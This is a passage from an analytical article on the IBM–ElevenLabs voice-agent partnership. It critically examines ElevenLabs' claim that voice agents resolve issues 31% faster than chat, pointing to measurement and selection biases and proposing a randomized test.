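| Speech-to-text | Watson or Deepgram | ElevenLabs |
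| Text-to-speech | ElevenLabs, Watson or Deepgram | ElevenLabs |

Under the documented setup, IBM owns most of what ElevenLabs calls the interaction layer. The client can switch to either of two other voice suppliers by editing a configuration. IBM has little reason to favor ElevenLabs, and IBM's *Beyond chatbots* also promotes customer service agents with Deepgram. ElevenLabs still gains access to IBM's clients, and this income presumably counts toward the 55% from enterprises, but it isn't income from agents.

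Even the arrangement Kramer and Aziza described leaves IBM with a claim on the customer relationship. In October, IBM introduced a gateway for finding and controlling agents built on other companies' platforms. According to *IBM watsonx Orchestrate advances enterprise AI agent management with new capabilities* (Livingston, 2026), clients can now talk to those agents through IBM's own chat and channels. Livingston presents this as a way to avoid "standardizing on one platform", though the client would then depend on IBM's platform.

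The two companies can work together for now because IBM is strongest in clients' internal systems and ElevenLabs in live conversation. Memory could strain the partnership. A record of what each customer has said is useful to every agent a company runs, so IBM would want that record in the shared layer, but ElevenLabs plans to keep it in ElevenAgents.

### Do voice agents resolve issues faster?

ElevenLabs says its customers' voice agents resolve issues 31% faster on average than their chat agents, which is its most specific claim about results. It attributes the figure to "a recent analysis of our customers" but gives no sample size or definitions. "31% faster" could mean that voice takes 31% less time, so that an issue that takes ten minutes by chat takes 6.9 minutes by voice, or that voice is 1.31 times as fast, so that it takes 7.6 minutes.

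People speak faster than they type, so some difference is plausible. But customers usually choose their own channel, and they may bring different problems to each. Suppose a question about an order takes three minutes and a disputed bill takes nine, whether by voice or chat. If 80% of callers have the simple question but only half of chat users do, calls average 4.2 minutes and chats average six. Voice would look 30% faster even though each problem takes the same time on both channels.

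Times are also hard to compare across the two channels, because callers stay on the line while someone on WhatsApp may answer a question an hour later, after a meeting. If ElevenLabs counted that hour, it measured how people use WhatsApp more than how well the agent worked. Counting only the time spent reading and writing would make the comparison fairer but leave out the customer's wait.

Counting only resolved issues can also skew the comparison between voice and chat. A caller with a complicated complaint may hang up or ask for a person, which would drop that call from the average, while a chat user with the same complaint might persist and make chat look slow. The result also depends on what counts as resolved, since the language model that evaluates calls in ElevenAgents can't verify that a refund reached the customer's bank account. Anthony's article claims that letting callers interrupt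 agents shortens calls and raises satisfaction, but calls also get shorter when callers give up.

ElevenLabs sells both voice and chat agents, and even a perfect comparison of the two would not show how its agents compare with competitors' products. A real 31% advantage for voice would be a reason to buy a voice agent, but not necessarily from ElevenLabs.

ElevenLabs' customer lists also have a selection problem. *How Top Brands are Introducing Voice Agents for Faster Resolution Times* promotes deployments at Klarna, Revolut and Deliveroo, but businesses whose trials failed are unlikely to appear in such material. ElevenLabs also reports that five of the ten largest technology companies and five of the ten largest insurers use its technology in daily operations. A company would meet that description even if only its marketing team used the technology, to narrate training videos. Stripe, Deutsche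 Telekom and the governments of Ukraine and Greece are better evidence that customers use its voice agents, because ElevenLabs names them as users of ElevenAgents.

A business with both phone and chat support could test the 31% claim by randomly offering a call to half the customers who ask for help on its website and a chat to the other half. It would count everyone in each group, including those who gave up or asked for a person, and record how long each problem took to fix. It should also count repeat contacts, because a quick call doesn't save time if the customer has to call again.
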